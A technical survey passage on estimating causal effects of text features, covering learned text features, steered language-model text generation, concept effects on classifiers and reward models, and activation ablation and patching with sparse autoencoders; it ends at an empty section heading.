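If we ignore the margin $\varepsilon$, a score that picks out the polite emails gives 0.4 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.016. This is the effect of politeness, 0.10, multiplied by $\pi(1-\pi)=0.16$. A score that picks out the billing emails gives 0.4 × 0.02 − 0.1 × 0.08 = 0. The invoice number, which predicted replies better than politeness did, would also give zero.

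The analyst can set a budget for the average score, which controls how common the feature may be. A small budget can give a misleading answer. If the score can depend on topic and the budget allows only a tenth of the emails to have the feature, the search will choose the polite technical emails because they have the largest difference, even though politeness adds 0.10 on both topics. Their difference is larger only because most technical emails are curt, which lowers the average they are compared with.

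The objective has a causal interpretation if whole texts satisfy consistency and no unmeasured confounding given $X$, and if the feature meets two further conditions. First, both high and low scores must be possible at every combination of content and background. Second, changing the feature must not systematically change properties that $R$ leaves out, since the estimate would then include the effects of those properties too. These two conditions must hold for every feature in the search, because the analyst doesn't know beforehand which one it will return, so they are much more demanding here than in a study of politeness alone.

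The algorithm has three steps:

1. Fit a model that predicts the outcome from content and background, preferably with cross-fitting, and subtract its predictions from the recorded outcomes.
2. Train a network $f$ to maximize the average of its scores multiplied by these differences, subject to the margin and any budget.
3. Compare high-scoring and low-scoring texts to work out what the feature is, and recalculate the objective on held-out data.

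The held-out data are essential because a flexible network could memorize the emails in step 2 and give a high score to every one that got an answer. This would raise the training objective to 0.195, twelve times the value for politeness, but the score would be useless on new emails.

### What the held-out interval covers

The learned score $\hat f$ is a fixed function after training. Wibisono and Wang prove that the average of $\hat f(A,X)(Y-m(R,X))$ over a large held-out sample is approximately normal around its true value, so we can compute an ordinary confidence interval. If the search had found politeness exactly, the standard error with 500 held-out emails would be 0.013, and a typical interval would run from −0.010 to 0.042.

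The interval measures the uncertainty in one finished score. It does not account for the possibility that another feature matters more, or that a search on a new training sample would have returned a different result. Wibisono and Wang state that their theorem gives no post-selection inference for the best feature, and they recommend the method mainly for exploration. The interval also doesn't show whether the analyst has named the feature correctly or whether $X$ contains every confounder.

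Errors in the outcome model $m$ can also distort the objective. If $m$ were too high by 0.02 for every email, the objective for politeness would fall by 0.01, more than half of its true value. Using $f-\pi$ instead of $f$ would make the objective less sensitive to such errors because, as with the doubly robust score, the remaining bias would be a product of the errors in $m$ and $\pi$.

### Formal comments and rotated digits

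In one test, Wibisono and Wang paired real comments from Yahoo Answers with simulated outcomes that depended only on whether a comment was formal. Their search using sentence embeddings reached a held-out objective of 1.4, compared with 2.0 for a perfect split between formal and informal comments. The best split by a topic model reached 0.24, since people write both formally and informally on the same topics.

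One test used images of handwritten digits rotated by up to 70 degrees in either direction. Rotation in one direction raised the simulated outcome for odd digits and lowered it for even ones. The learned score reflected this reversal. Odd digits with scores below 0.2 had an average rotation of −21.1 degrees, and those with scores above 0.8 had an average of 28.7. For even digits, the averages were 26.8 and −32.5.

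Both tests show that the search can recover a feature the researchers planted. The digits were an easy case because rotation could change the outcome by up to 14 units, while the noise had a standard deviation of 1. Whether someone answers an email is much less predictable, and several features of its wording may each have a small effect.

Restricting the search to features that a writer can change is also difficult. A customer with a technical fault can't turn it into a billing question, so the search should cover style but not content. But Wibisono and Wang could predict from two existing style embeddings whether a review concerned food or drink, with 97% and 96% accuracy. A search over such embeddings could return a feature that is partly about topic.

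On simple artificial reviews, their own method for separating style from content reduced this accuracy to 52%, about the same as guessing. It did badly on 20,000 news headlines, where the "style" it learned was mostly grammatical structure. They rewrote a headline about Australians and their lettuce in the style of another headline, and the result began "How to farm in Australian wildlife".

### Writing the treatments with a steered model

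A feature found in existing texts is still only a hypothesis. To test it on people, a researcher needs texts that contain more or less of it. Feldman and colleagues produce these by steering a language model, in four stages:

1. **Probing.** They compare each SAE feature's average activation in two labelled groups, such as civil and uncivil comments, and keep between 16 and 256 features with the largest differences. A sparse logistic regression then predicts the label from these features. They favour features that rank highly for many choices of how many to keep, and a researcher reads short descriptions of these and picks the ones worth testing.
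2. **Steering.** The language model writes a comment on a source text while they increase the chosen feature's activation at each step by $\alpha\lVert a\rVert$, where $\lVert a\rVert$ is the length of the model's activation vector. With 25 values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1.2 and 300 source texts, they get 7,500 comments per feature.
3. **Intensity.** They measure how strongly a comment expresses the feature by the cosine similarity between the model's activations and the feature's direction, averaged over the comment's tokens.
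4. **Coherence.** Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, grades each comment from 0 to 3 for coherence and fluency.

The IC score combines the last two measurements, and is high when intensity rises strongly and steadily with $\alpha$ and the comments remain readable. Features in the middle layers scored highest in all three models tested. In Gemma 2, the average score was 4.20 in the middle layer, compared with 1.16 in an early layer and 2.25 in a late one. Some features did not respond to steering at all, and others showed no response at first and then jumped.

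Steering can inflate the measured intensity, because adding a direction to the activations makes them more similar to that direction whatever words the model then writes. At $\alpha=0.5$, an activation vector initially at right angles to the direction would have a cosine similarity of 0.45 with it. Intensity should therefore be measured while the model rereads the finished comment without steering. Feldman and colleagues describe intensity as measured from the text, but their formula uses the steered activations.

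Even with a good measurement, the steered comments are not clean counterfactuals. Besides strengthening related features, steering can change much else in a comment, because a language model generates each word based on the previous ones. A small difference near the beginning can change the examples and opinions that follow, and the comment's length. Feldman and colleagues therefore call the steered comments "quasi-counterfactuals".

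Suppose steering makes comments politer, which raises readers' agreement by 3 points, but also vaguer, which lowers it by 2. A randomized experiment will measure the total effect of steering, a rise of 1 point, which understates the 3-point effect of politeness.

Feldman and colleagues reduce some of these differences by keeping only source texts that have at least one comment in each of the high-intensity and low-intensity groups, and by weighting the comments so that each source text counts equally in both. This balances the subjects that the comments respond to, but it can't balance the properties of the comments that steering changed. They also discard incoherent comments, which may create a new difference. If strongly steered comments tend to stay coherent only when they are short, the high-intensity group will end up with shorter comments.

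For the differences that remain, they adjust for residualised embeddings, which they have tested on simulated outcomes but not on human readers.

Researchers could use a different steering method in the pipeline. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge benchmark results in which SAEs did worse than other methods, while *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. A better method would produce more convincing variants, but researchers would still have to check what else had changed.

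### The effect of a direction and the effect of a concept

A steering direction that a researcher labels "politeness" may not match what people mean by the word. In the working paper *One Concept at a Time*, Sood (2025) argues that an effect estimated along a learned direction is specific to the representation that supplied the direction and should not be read as a universal effect of the human concept.

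Sood's method starts with pairs of texts that differ mainly in one concept, such as two versions of a letter that are alike except in how respectful they are. The analyst computes a model's activations $h$ for both versions, takes the differences, and uses principal component analysis to find the few directions $U$ that account for most of them. Each text in the main dataset then has a position $z=U^\top h$ along those directions and a remainder $r=h-Uz$. The analyst uses double machine learning to estimate $\theta$ in

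$$E[Y\mid z,r,X]\approx z^\top\theta+g(r,X).$$

The coefficient $\theta$ is local because it is an average slope over the texts in the data. Making a civil email effusive may do nothing, even if making a rude one civil may help a great deal. The coefficient also depends on the model. Suppose politeness adds 0.10 to the reply rate and an extra 20 words subtract 0.03. If one unit along the direction makes an email politer and 20 words longer in one model, but only politer in another, the effect is 0.07 in the first model and 0.10 in the second, and each is correct for its own direction.

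When we hold $r$ fixed, overlap again fails if $r$ still predicts a text's tone, and $\theta$ excludes any part of the concept's effect that works through features recorded in $r$.

Sood proposes checks that can reject a direction before anyone estimates an effect:

- A few directions should account for most of the differences between paired texts.
- Two random halves of the pairs should give similar directions.
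- Position along the direction should agree with people's or models' ratings of the concept.
- Position should not be strongly related to length, sentiment or topic.

If the first two checks fail, or the agreement with ratings is very weak, the analyst should conclude that this model has no clean direction for the concept. The analyst also needs to repeat the checks on the main dataset, because a direction learned from short invented emails may represent something else in long real ones. The paper does not apply the checks to data, so it does not show how many concepts would pass.

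Drawing conclusions about politeness from $\theta$ requires two further links. The first is between the recorded data and an intervention, where Sood assumes that small changes in $z$ made by steering affect the outcome in the same way as naturally occurring differences in $z$. An experiment can test this assumption by randomizing the steering strength and comparing the resulting slope with $\theta$.

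The other connects the direction to the concept, and it requires readers to report what they perceive. Suppose steering raises the share of emails that readers perceive as polite from 0.40 to 0.70, and raises the reply rate by 0.03. Using the steering as an instrument for perceived politeness gives an effect of 0.03/0.30 = 0.10. This number does not depend on the arbitrary units of $z$, so researchers can compare it across models. As with the writing assistant, the estimate is wrong if steering also affects replies in some other way, such as making the emails longer. Readers should therefore rate the emails for other qualities as well as politeness, and researchers should compare the emails' lengths.

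## Effects on a model's output, measured by editing its inputs

Suppose the company trains a classifier on its old emails to predict whether the desk will answer a new one within a day. The company can give the classifier both a polite and a curt version of any email, so the priority contracts can't bias the comparison. They may have influenced what the classifier learned, but once it is trained, its prediction depends only on the text. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* that the input always causes a model's prediction but rarely causes the attribute the model is trained to predict.

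Confounding can still arise in two ways. If the company compares the predictions for polite and curt emails it already has, the difference will include the effect of topic. If it edits the emails instead, the edits may change more than the tone.

### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of a concept $C$, such as the presence of a car in a picture, on a classifier $f$ as

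$$\text{CaCE}(C,f)=E_g[f(X)\mid do(C=1)]-E_g[f(X)\mid do(C=0)].$$

This is the average treatment effect with the model's output as the outcome. The subscript $g$ is the process that produces the inputs. This process matters because pasting a car into a photograph is a different intervention from photographing a street with a car in it. The definition also assumes separability.

Goyal and colleagues trained networks to classify pictures of a single bar as horizontal or vertical, and measured the effect of the bar's colour. They could recolour a bar without changing anything else, so they knew the true effect. The table compares the true effect with the raw difference in predictions between red and green bars, and with TCAV. TCAV finds a direction in the network's activations that represents the concept, then measures how often moving in that direction would raise the score for a class.

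| Horizontal bars that are red | Vertical bars that are red | True effect | Raw difference | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The raw difference in the first row comes from the choice of test pictures. Assuming equal numbers of horizontal and vertical bars, 60% of the red bars and 40% of the green ones are horizontal, so a perfect classifier that ignored colour would show a difference of 0.20.

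For most pictures, which are harder to edit than these, Goyal and colleagues used a variational autoencoder, a network that generates a picture from a concept label and a vector describing everything else. They either generated both versions of a picture from the same vector, or generated only the altered version and compared it with the original. For the bars in the last row, the first method gave 0.59 and the second gave 0.30. The first was also much closer to the true effect of 0.69 in a test with photographs of bathrooms and showers, giving 0.65 where the second gave 0.35. The two did about equally well on coloured digits. The first method probably did better where it did because generated pictures differ from real ones in many small ways, and these differences partly cancel when both pictures are generated.

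The autoencoder may have learned that cars and bicycles go together, and so add a car when generating a bicycle. Goyal and colleagues suggest checking that a randomly assigned dummy concept has no estimated effect. Their method passed, with an estimate of 0.003, but the test can't detect errors like the added car, because a dummy concept is unrelated to everything else in the pictures.

### Removing a concept from the representation

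In 2021, language models were not yet reliable enough at rewriting texts for this purpose. Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021), in *CausaLM*, therefore changed the representation instead of the text. They trained BERT further with the loss

$$L_{\text{words}}+L_{\text{next}}+L_{\text{control}}-\lambda L_{\text{treated}}.$$

The first two terms train BERT on its usual tasks of predicting hidden words and whether one sentence follows another. The third trains it to keep a concept that might be a confounder, and the last trains it to make the treated concept hard to predict. The analyst needs a causal diagram to decide which concepts to keep. Feder and colleagues then trained one classifier on the original representation and another on the altered one, and measured how much their predictions differed.

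In one test, deleting the adjectives from product and film reviews changed a sentiment classifier's predicted probabilities by 0.397, summed over the classes, and CausaLM estimated 0.385. CausaLM was less accurate on small effects. It estimated that a person's gender changed a mood classifier's predictions by 0.125 (the true figure was 0.086) and that race changed them by 0.046 (the true figure was 0.014). An erasure method with no step to preserve other concepts estimated 0.313 for gender and 0.591 for race.

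CausaLM may overestimate small effects because it compares two separately trained classifiers. The classifiers will disagree about some texts for reasons unrelated to the concept, and these disagreements can't cancel because the method averages their absolute sizes. Averaging absolute sizes also makes the baseline, the raw difference, look worse than it is. The raw difference for adjectives was only 0.01, but this baseline averages the predictions before taking absolute values, so the effects of "lovely" and "awful" can cancel.

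### Restaurant reviews edited by people

For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid crowdworkers to edit 2,299 restaurant reviews. The workers rewrote each review so that its assessment of the food, service, ambiance or noise became positive, negative or absent, and tried to leave the rest unchanged. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five other workers labelled each text on all four aspects and gave it an overall rating from one to five stars. For 99% of the edits, a majority agreed that the aspect had changed as intended.

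If $x$ and $x'$ are two versions of a review that differ in one aspect, the effect of the change on the output of a classifier $f$ is $f(x')-f(x)$. Abraham and colleagues used these differences to grade methods meant to explain what drives a classifier's predictions. A method's error is the average distance between its estimate and the actual difference.

The comparison also included a very simple baseline. To estimate what would happen if the food in a review became bad, it finds another customer's review that describes bad food and rates the other three aspects the same way, then compares the classifier's predictions for the two reviews. No established method clearly beat this baseline, and only two matched the best score on any of the three distance measures. The comparison was not entirely fair, because the baseline used predicted labels for all four aspects and was given the change to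 estimate. TCAV and CausaLM had neither, and CausaLM can only estimate the effect of removing a concept.

### Texts generated from a causal model

A person who edits a review has to guess what else the customer would have written differently. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon et al., 2026) avoids this guess by specifying the process that generates the texts. One of its three datasets contains personal statements from job applicants. A set of equations with random noise determines each applicant's gender, education, work experience and other attributes. GPT-4o then writes the statement from these values, an invented persona and a template taken from a real statement, with random sampling turned off.

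Each counterfactual comes from changing one attribute, keeping the noise the same, and recalculating every attribute that depends on the changed one. GPT-4o then writes the statement again with the same persona and template. The other two datasets contain interviews with nurses about workplace violence and forum posts about medical symptoms. Each dataset has about 1,000 pairs of texts.

The resulting effect includes the effects of other features that change as a consequence. In the job applications, gender affects education and experience, so changing an applicant's gender may also change their degree. Isolating the effect of gender would require keeping the degree fixed.

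Toker and colleagues grade explanations by their error, as in CEBaB, and by a new measure called order-faithfulness. For two possible changes to the same text, let $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ be the true changes in the model's predictions and $M_1$ and $M_2$ the explanation's scores. Order-faithfulness is the share of output classes for which

$$\operatorname{sign}(\Delta_1-\Delta_2)=\operatorname{sign}(M_1-M_2),$$

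averaged over texts and pairs of changes. Suppose a better degree raises the predicted probability that an applicant is outstanding by 0.20 and more experience raises it by 0.30. Scores of 2 and 7 for these changes would have the right order, even though they are on a different scale. Random scores would be right about half the time.

The table gives averages over five models and all three datasets, except for LEACE, which the researchers tested only with open models on the medical posts.

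| Method | Error (0 is perfect) | Order-faithfulness (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, encoder trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching, general sentence embeddings | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Counterfactuals written by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Concept erasure with LEACE | 0.65 | 0.46 |

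Like the CEBaB baseline, the matching methods find an existing text that has the changed concept and is otherwise similar. The best one measures similarity with an encoder trained to predict the same label as the models under study. It did particularly well when the model under study was also a trained encoder (an error of 0.16) and less well for GPT-4o (0.48). Its order-faithfulness averaged 0.74, so it got about a quarter of the comparisons wrong.

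On CEBaB, counterfactuals from language models had outperformed matching. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models imitate human editors well, which CEBaB rewards, whereas LIBERTy rewards agreement with the equations. The editing model had information about which attributes could change as a consequence, but not about how much they would change, so its low score is weak evidence against using language models to estimate isolated effects.

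Toker and colleagues also used the pairs to measure how strongly demographic attributes affect each model's output. In the job applications, race, gender and age affected GPT-4o's output less than the equations would justify. They attribute this to training intended to reduce bias. Another possible explanation is that GPT-4o was not trained on the invented relationships in the data, whereas three of the other models were. In the interviews about workplace violence, race affected GPT-4o's output more than any other model's.

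### What a reward model rewards

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) estimate how much a feature raises the score a reward model gives an answer. They prompt GPT-4o to rewrite each answer so that only the feature changes, but GPT-4o also tends to make other changes, such as correcting spelling, even when told not to. Comparing an original full of typos with its corrected rewrite would therefore measure the effect of the typos as well as that of the feature.

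One method uses GPT-4o to rewrite each answer twice, then compares the two rewrites. For example, GPT-4o makes a polite answer curt, then makes the curt version polite again. Both rewrites have had their typos corrected because GPT-4o produced both.

Suppose a reward model adds 1 point for politeness and subtracts 2 for typos. Half of the answers are polite, and typos appear in 40% of the polite answers and 10% of the rest. The rewriter removes all typos.

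| Comparison | Polite originals | Curt originals | Estimated average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite originals with curt originals | – | – | 0.4 |
| Original with rewrite | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Rewrite with rewrite of the rewrite | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

For the polite originals, a single rewrite compares an average score of 1 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.2 with a score of 0 for the tidy curt versions. For the curt originals, it compares a score of 1 for the tidy polite versions with the originals' average score of −0.2. The two errors have opposite signs and would cancel if typos were equally common in both groups. A single rewrite can therefore give the right average effect and still be badly wrong for each group.

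To see what double rewriting assumes, write $W$ for the feature, $Z$ for the properties that rewriting never changes, and $\xi$ for the properties that it might change. Suppose the reward is a sum, $r(W,Z)+s(\xi)$. If the original has properties $\xi$, the first rewrite $\xi'$ and the second $\xi''$, the estimates for a polite original are

$$\text{single: } r(1,Z)-r(0,Z)+s(\xi)-s(\xi'),\qquad \text{double: } r(1,Z)-r(0,Z)+s(\xi'')-s(\xi').$$

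The last two terms of the double estimate cancel on average if $\xi'$ and $\xi''$ have the same distribution. This requires the side effects of rewriting to be the same in both directions and not to accumulate. Suppose every rewrite added 20 words and the reward model gave 0.01 points per word. The second rewrite would be 20 words longer than the first and would score 0.2 points higher because of its length. The estimates would then be 1.2 for polite originals and 0.8 for curt ones.

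Double rewriting also requires the reward to be a sum of separate contributions from politeness and typos. If politeness earned its point only in answers without typos, its true effect on the polite originals would be 0.6, but double rewriting would still give 1.0 because it measures the effect only in typo-free answers. Reber and colleagues describe their assumptions as sufficient conditions, meant to show that the method can work.

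Double rewriting was tested by adding typos to film reviews that began with a vowel. A review's first letter should not affect a reward model's score. In one example, the original scored −7.6, and both the first rewrite, which began with a consonant, and the second rewrite scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite therefore gives an effect of −2.0 for beginning with a vowel, while comparing the two rewrites gives zero. Across the dataset, the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero as more typos were added, while the other two estimates became increasingly negative.

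On several leading reward models, raw comparisons gave much larger estimates of the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than double rewriting did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known bias towards long answers may be mainly an artefact of raw comparisons. They also studied a reward model from NCSOFT, whose developers had tried to remove such biases from an earlier model. Reber and colleagues estimate that the length bias fell less than it first appeared to, and that the new model may have started to penalise complexity.

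The true effects on these models are unknown. GPT-4o also can't lengthen an answer without adding content, so the result describes the effect of the kind of lengthening that GPT-4o does. Even if the average effect is small, a language model trained on these rewards could still learn to write long answers, because training favors whatever scores highest, which may be quite unlike the test texts.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses similar rewrites to train reward models, and likewise treats the rewrites as imperfect approximations. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) use rewrites to check a language model's explanations of a reward model's scores. If the explanation is that the reward model scores answers with concrete examples higher, they add examples to the lower-scoring of two answers and remove them from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes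 if the first answer's score rises and the second's falls.

Requiring both changes gives some protection against side effects, since a rewriter that improves every input would pass the first test but tend to fail the second. He and colleagues trained their explainer on the results of such tests, but at most 48% of its explanations passed both. If each rewrite were equally likely to raise or lower the score, independently of the other, 25% would pass both tests by chance.

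### A feature's effect in the world and on a model

Even if we know exactly how much a reward model favours long answers, we don't know whether that is a fault, because people may find longer answers more useful. To judge the model, we need to compare the feature's effect on its output with the feature's effect on what the model is supposed to predict.

CEBaB allows this comparison because people rated the edited reviews. The table shows how many stars a review gained, in human ratings and in a BERT classifier's predictions, when one aspect changed from negative to positive.

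| Aspect | Effect on human ratings | Effect on BERT's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

The two columns have the same order, and Abraham and colleagues regard them as well aligned, but service had about a 45% larger effect on BERT than on people. Some of the difference could come from averaging over different sets of reviews. Customers who like the service may also usually like the rest of the meal, so BERT could have learned to treat good service as a sign of other good things.

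Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023), in *Causal Effect Regularization*, try to make the two effects equal. They first estimate the effect $\hat\tau_i$ of each attribute $i$ on the true label. They then train a classifier with the loss

$$L_{\text{task}}+R\sum_i E\big[\big(f(x)-f(x'_i)-\hat\tau_i\big)^2\big],$$

where $x'_i$ is the input with attribute $i$ removed and $R$ sets the strength of the penalty.

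In the earlier example where every billing email quoted an invoice number, the invoice number had no effect on replies and politeness added 0.10. Suppose the company's classifier raises its prediction by 0.30 for an invoice number and by 0.15 for politeness. The penalty is (0.30 − 0)² + (0.15 − 0.10)² = 0.0925, and nearly all of it comes from the invoice number. Reducing the penalty may make the classifier less accurate on emails like the old ones, because an invoice number does identify billing questions. It helps if that association changes, for instance because new software adds an invoice number to every email.

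The first stage faces the problems that the model's own output avoids. If annotators assigned the labels by reading the text, we can write

$$P(Y\mid do(A=a))=\sum_x P(Y\mid X=x)\,P(X=x\mid do(A=a)),$$

where $A$ is the attribute. The second factor comes from edited texts and the first from the labelled data, provided that the data include texts like the edited ones. For labels that don't come from the text, Kumar and colleagues show that the effects are still identified in a setting where the analyst has recorded every attribute that causes the label. The support desk's hidden contracts would violate that condition.

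Their estimates show how large the errors can be. They used attributes whose true effect was zero and varied how often the attribute agreed with the label or with a cause of the label. At 50% agreement, the attribute is unrelated to the label or cause it is compared with. These results come from the more sophisticated of their two estimators.

| Dataset | 50% agreement | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
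| Invented sentences, confounder recorded | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Invented sentences, confounder hidden | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Handwritten digits, rotation as the attribute | −0.01 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

Kumar and colleagues prove that the method can work even with inaccurate effect estimates, as long as they rank the attributes correctly. In the simplest case, with one attribute that matters and one that doesn't, the method chooses the correct classifier whenever the first has the larger estimated effect. But the proof uses a different penalty, which shrinks the weight on each attribute in proportion to $1/|\hat\tau_i|$. It also assumes that the representation already stores the attributes separately.

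The penalty in the loss above pulls the classifier towards the estimate, even if the estimate is wrong. If ordinary training would produce a classifier whose prediction changed by 0.90 with an irrelevant attribute, an estimate of 0.70 would still reduce its reliance on that attribute. If the prediction would have changed by only 0.30, the same estimate would increase that reliance. This may explain why the method generally reduced reliance on irrelevant attributes in the experiments despite the poor estimates, since the errors were largest where ordinary training was also most likely to make classifiers use the attribute. An estimate with the wrong sign would be worse. In the earlier example, where adjusting for topic but not contracts gave −0.10, the penalty would train the classifier to give polite emails lower scores.

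Even a correctly estimated effect can be the wrong one for a model to match. Kumar and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the sentiment of tweets, and assumed that the author's race had no effect on the true label. If annotators had judged the same sentiment more harshly in African American English, race would have affected their labels, and a classifier that matched this effect would reproduce their prejudice.

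In LIBERTy's medical posts, the disease causes the symptoms, so deleting the mention of a headache from a post can change a classifier's diagnosis but not the patient's illness. Kumar and colleagues say their method offers no guarantee for such data. With perfect estimates, the method would train the classifier to ignore every symptom.

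## Effects inside a model, measured by editing its activations

Even a careful rewrite of an email can change more than its tone. Researchers who have a model's weights can instead keep the email fixed and edit the model's activations. Suppose an SAE trained on the company's reply classifier has a feature that is active on polite emails. A researcher can set that feature to zero partway through the computation, run the remaining layers, and measure how much the prediction changes.

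This seems to give a causal effect without any assumption about confounding. The argument has four premises:

- The experimenter sets the feature's value, so nothing else causes it.
- The edit changes only that feature.
- The edited state is one that the model could have reached on its own.
- The feature stands for the concept it is named after.

When a researcher overwrites a feature's activation, the only secure claim is that nothing else causes the feature's value. Normally, an email's topic can affect both the politeness feature and the model's prediction. Overwriting the feature removes the arrows that point into it in the causal graph, which is what the do operator represents. The researcher can also run the model on the same email with and without the edit and observe both potential outcomes.

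### Ablation, patching and the first-order effect

An edit changes a model's activations $H$ on an input by $\Delta(H)$, so the output becomes $F(H+\Delta(H))$ instead of $F(H)$. Ablation removes a feature with activation $z$ and direction $d$ by setting $z$ to zero, which makes the edit $\Delta=-zd$. Some researchers set $z$ to its average value instead. Patching copies in activations from another run, for example from a run on the curt version of an email into the run on the polite version. Steering, which was used earlier to produce texts for human readers, adds a fixed multiple of $d$.

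The average effect of an edit is $E[F(H+\Delta(H))-F(H)]$. Measuring it separately for thousands of features is slow, so researchers often use the first-order effect,

$$\alpha(\Delta)=E\big[\Delta(H)^\top\nabla F(H)\big].$$

The gradient $\nabla F(H)$ gives the slope of the output in every direction. One backward pass computes it for a given input, however many features the researcher wants to compare.

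### What else an edit can change

An SAE usually has many more features than the activations have dimensions, so its directions can't all be at right angles. Suppose the directions for politeness and length have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Removing two units of politeness then also removes one unit along the length direction, and that may be why the prediction changes. The RAVEL benchmark tests whether an edit changes one attribute and spares the others. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) reports RAVEL scores of 0.61 to 0.66 for SAEs trained on Gemma 2, where 1 is perfect.

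An edit can also produce a state that no input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that assigns an input to class A if the total activation of its three hidden units is positive. Two of the units respond to natural class-A inputs, and the third is inactive on every natural input. Adding the average difference between the classes' activations to those of a class-B input makes the network classify it as A. But for one of the two class-B inputs, the whole total comes from the third unit. The edit changes that input's classification through a pathway the network never uses on natural inputs, so its success doesn't show how the network normally recognizes class A.

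Three common editing methods also moved the activations of real models away from their natural distribution. Grant and colleagues stress that this shift can be harmless, since later layers may ignore the unusual part of the change. The shift can also have effects that a narrow test would miss. In an extended version of their network, the same edit makes the network output class A in some contexts and an unrelated class C in others. This resembles a failure of overlap because no natural cases are comparable to the edited ones, but the network still returns an output.

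A feature can also be mislabelled. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe (a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's activations) that distinguished true statements from false ones. They told Gemma 2 to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly, then ablated 16 SAE features that were closely aligned with the probe and strongly affected the answer. This changed 86 of 800 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", and it did not make the answers more accurate. The features seem to push the model towards answering "True" rather than towards the correct answer.

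### When the gradient misleads about a full edit

The gradient can misestimate the effect of ablation because it describes a very small change, whereas ablation removes the whole feature. Suppose the classifier's prediction depends on the politeness activation $z$ as $0.30+0.20z-0.10z^2$, so that extra politeness helps less and less. At $z=1$, the prediction is 0.40 and the slope is zero. The first-order estimate of ablation's effect is therefore zero, but removing the feature lowers the prediction to 0.30.

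For a change $\delta$, the error in the first-order effect is

$$F(H+\delta)-F(H)-\delta^\top\nabla F(H)=\tfrac12\,\delta^\top\nabla^2F(H)\,\delta+\text{remainder}.$$

In the example, the second-order term is −0.10 and there is no remainder, so adding this term corrects the estimate completely.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared first-order, gradient-based estimates with actual patching in 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. In GPT-2, the gradient underestimated the effect of one attention head (a unit that moves information between words) by a factor of 4.4. The head ranked 7th by measured effect but 27th by the gradient estimate, and adding the second-order term moved it up to 12th.

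This correction needs only a little more computation, and it reduced the error in 13 of the 14 combinations. In the remaining one, the changes in activation were so large that the error rose from 22% to 47%. Splitting each change into five smaller steps reduced that error to 18%. Zhang and Wang also flag estimates whose second-order term is large relative to the first-order estimate. In one model, this method flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that bad. The safest approach is to use gradients to make a shortlist and then run the full edit on everything in it.

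### A feature that predicts the output and does nothing

Researchers often choose SAE features by how well they correlate with a behaviour, then edit them to change that behaviour. Return to the example where every billing email quotes an invoice number and no technical email does. Suppose the classifier has one feature for the invoice number, $x_1$, and one for billing, $x_2$, each equal to 1 or 0, and it predicts

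$$F(x_1,x_2)=0.32+0.46\,x_2.$$

The two features are equal on every email, so $x_1$ has a correlation of 1 with the prediction, and regressing the prediction on $x_1$ gives a slope of 0.46. But setting $x_1$ to zero does not change the prediction, because $x_1$ does not appear in the formula. Setting $x_2$ to zero lowers the prediction for every billing email by 0.46.

No amount of data on these emails would reveal the difference. For any number $c$, the classifier

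$$F_c(x_1,x_2)=0.32+0.46\,x_2+c\,(x_1-x_2)$$

makes the same predictions on all of them, but removing $x_1$ from a billing email changes its prediction by $-c$. The gradient settles the matter, since its first entry is $c$.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves a general version of this result. Let $V$ be the set of directions in which activations differ between natural inputs. If the average edit has any part outside $V$, the recorded activations and outputs are compatible with any value of the first-order effect. Correlations, differences between group averages, probe coefficients and other scores computed from those records therefore cannot determine the effect's size or sign. The proof assumes that the model could be any of a broad class of functions, so stronger assumptions about the model could narrow the range of possible effects.

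They also explain why a linear probe's prediction $\rho$ differs from the first-order effect $\alpha$:

$$\rho-\alpha=s+c-e.$$

The term $s$ arises when a line fitted across inputs has a different slope from the model's average local slope. The omitted-variable term $c$ arises when other features vary with the feature the probe reads but the edit does not change them. This term accounts for the whole gap in the invoice example. The term $e$ is the covariance between the size of the edit and the model's sensitivity to it. It matters for ablation because a feature's activation varies across inputs.

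The probe's estimate can differ from the first-order effect and still be right about the full edit. In one example from Guo and colleagues, a single feature $z$ is equally likely to be 0 or 2, and the output is $z^2/4$. The probe predicts an average ablation effect of −0.5, while the first-order effect is −1. Removing the feature lowers the output from 1 to 0 in half of the cases, so the true average effect is −0.5. The probe is right because ablation moves the feature from 2 to 0, both of which occur naturally, and no other feature varies with it.

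### How well the scores predicted measured effects

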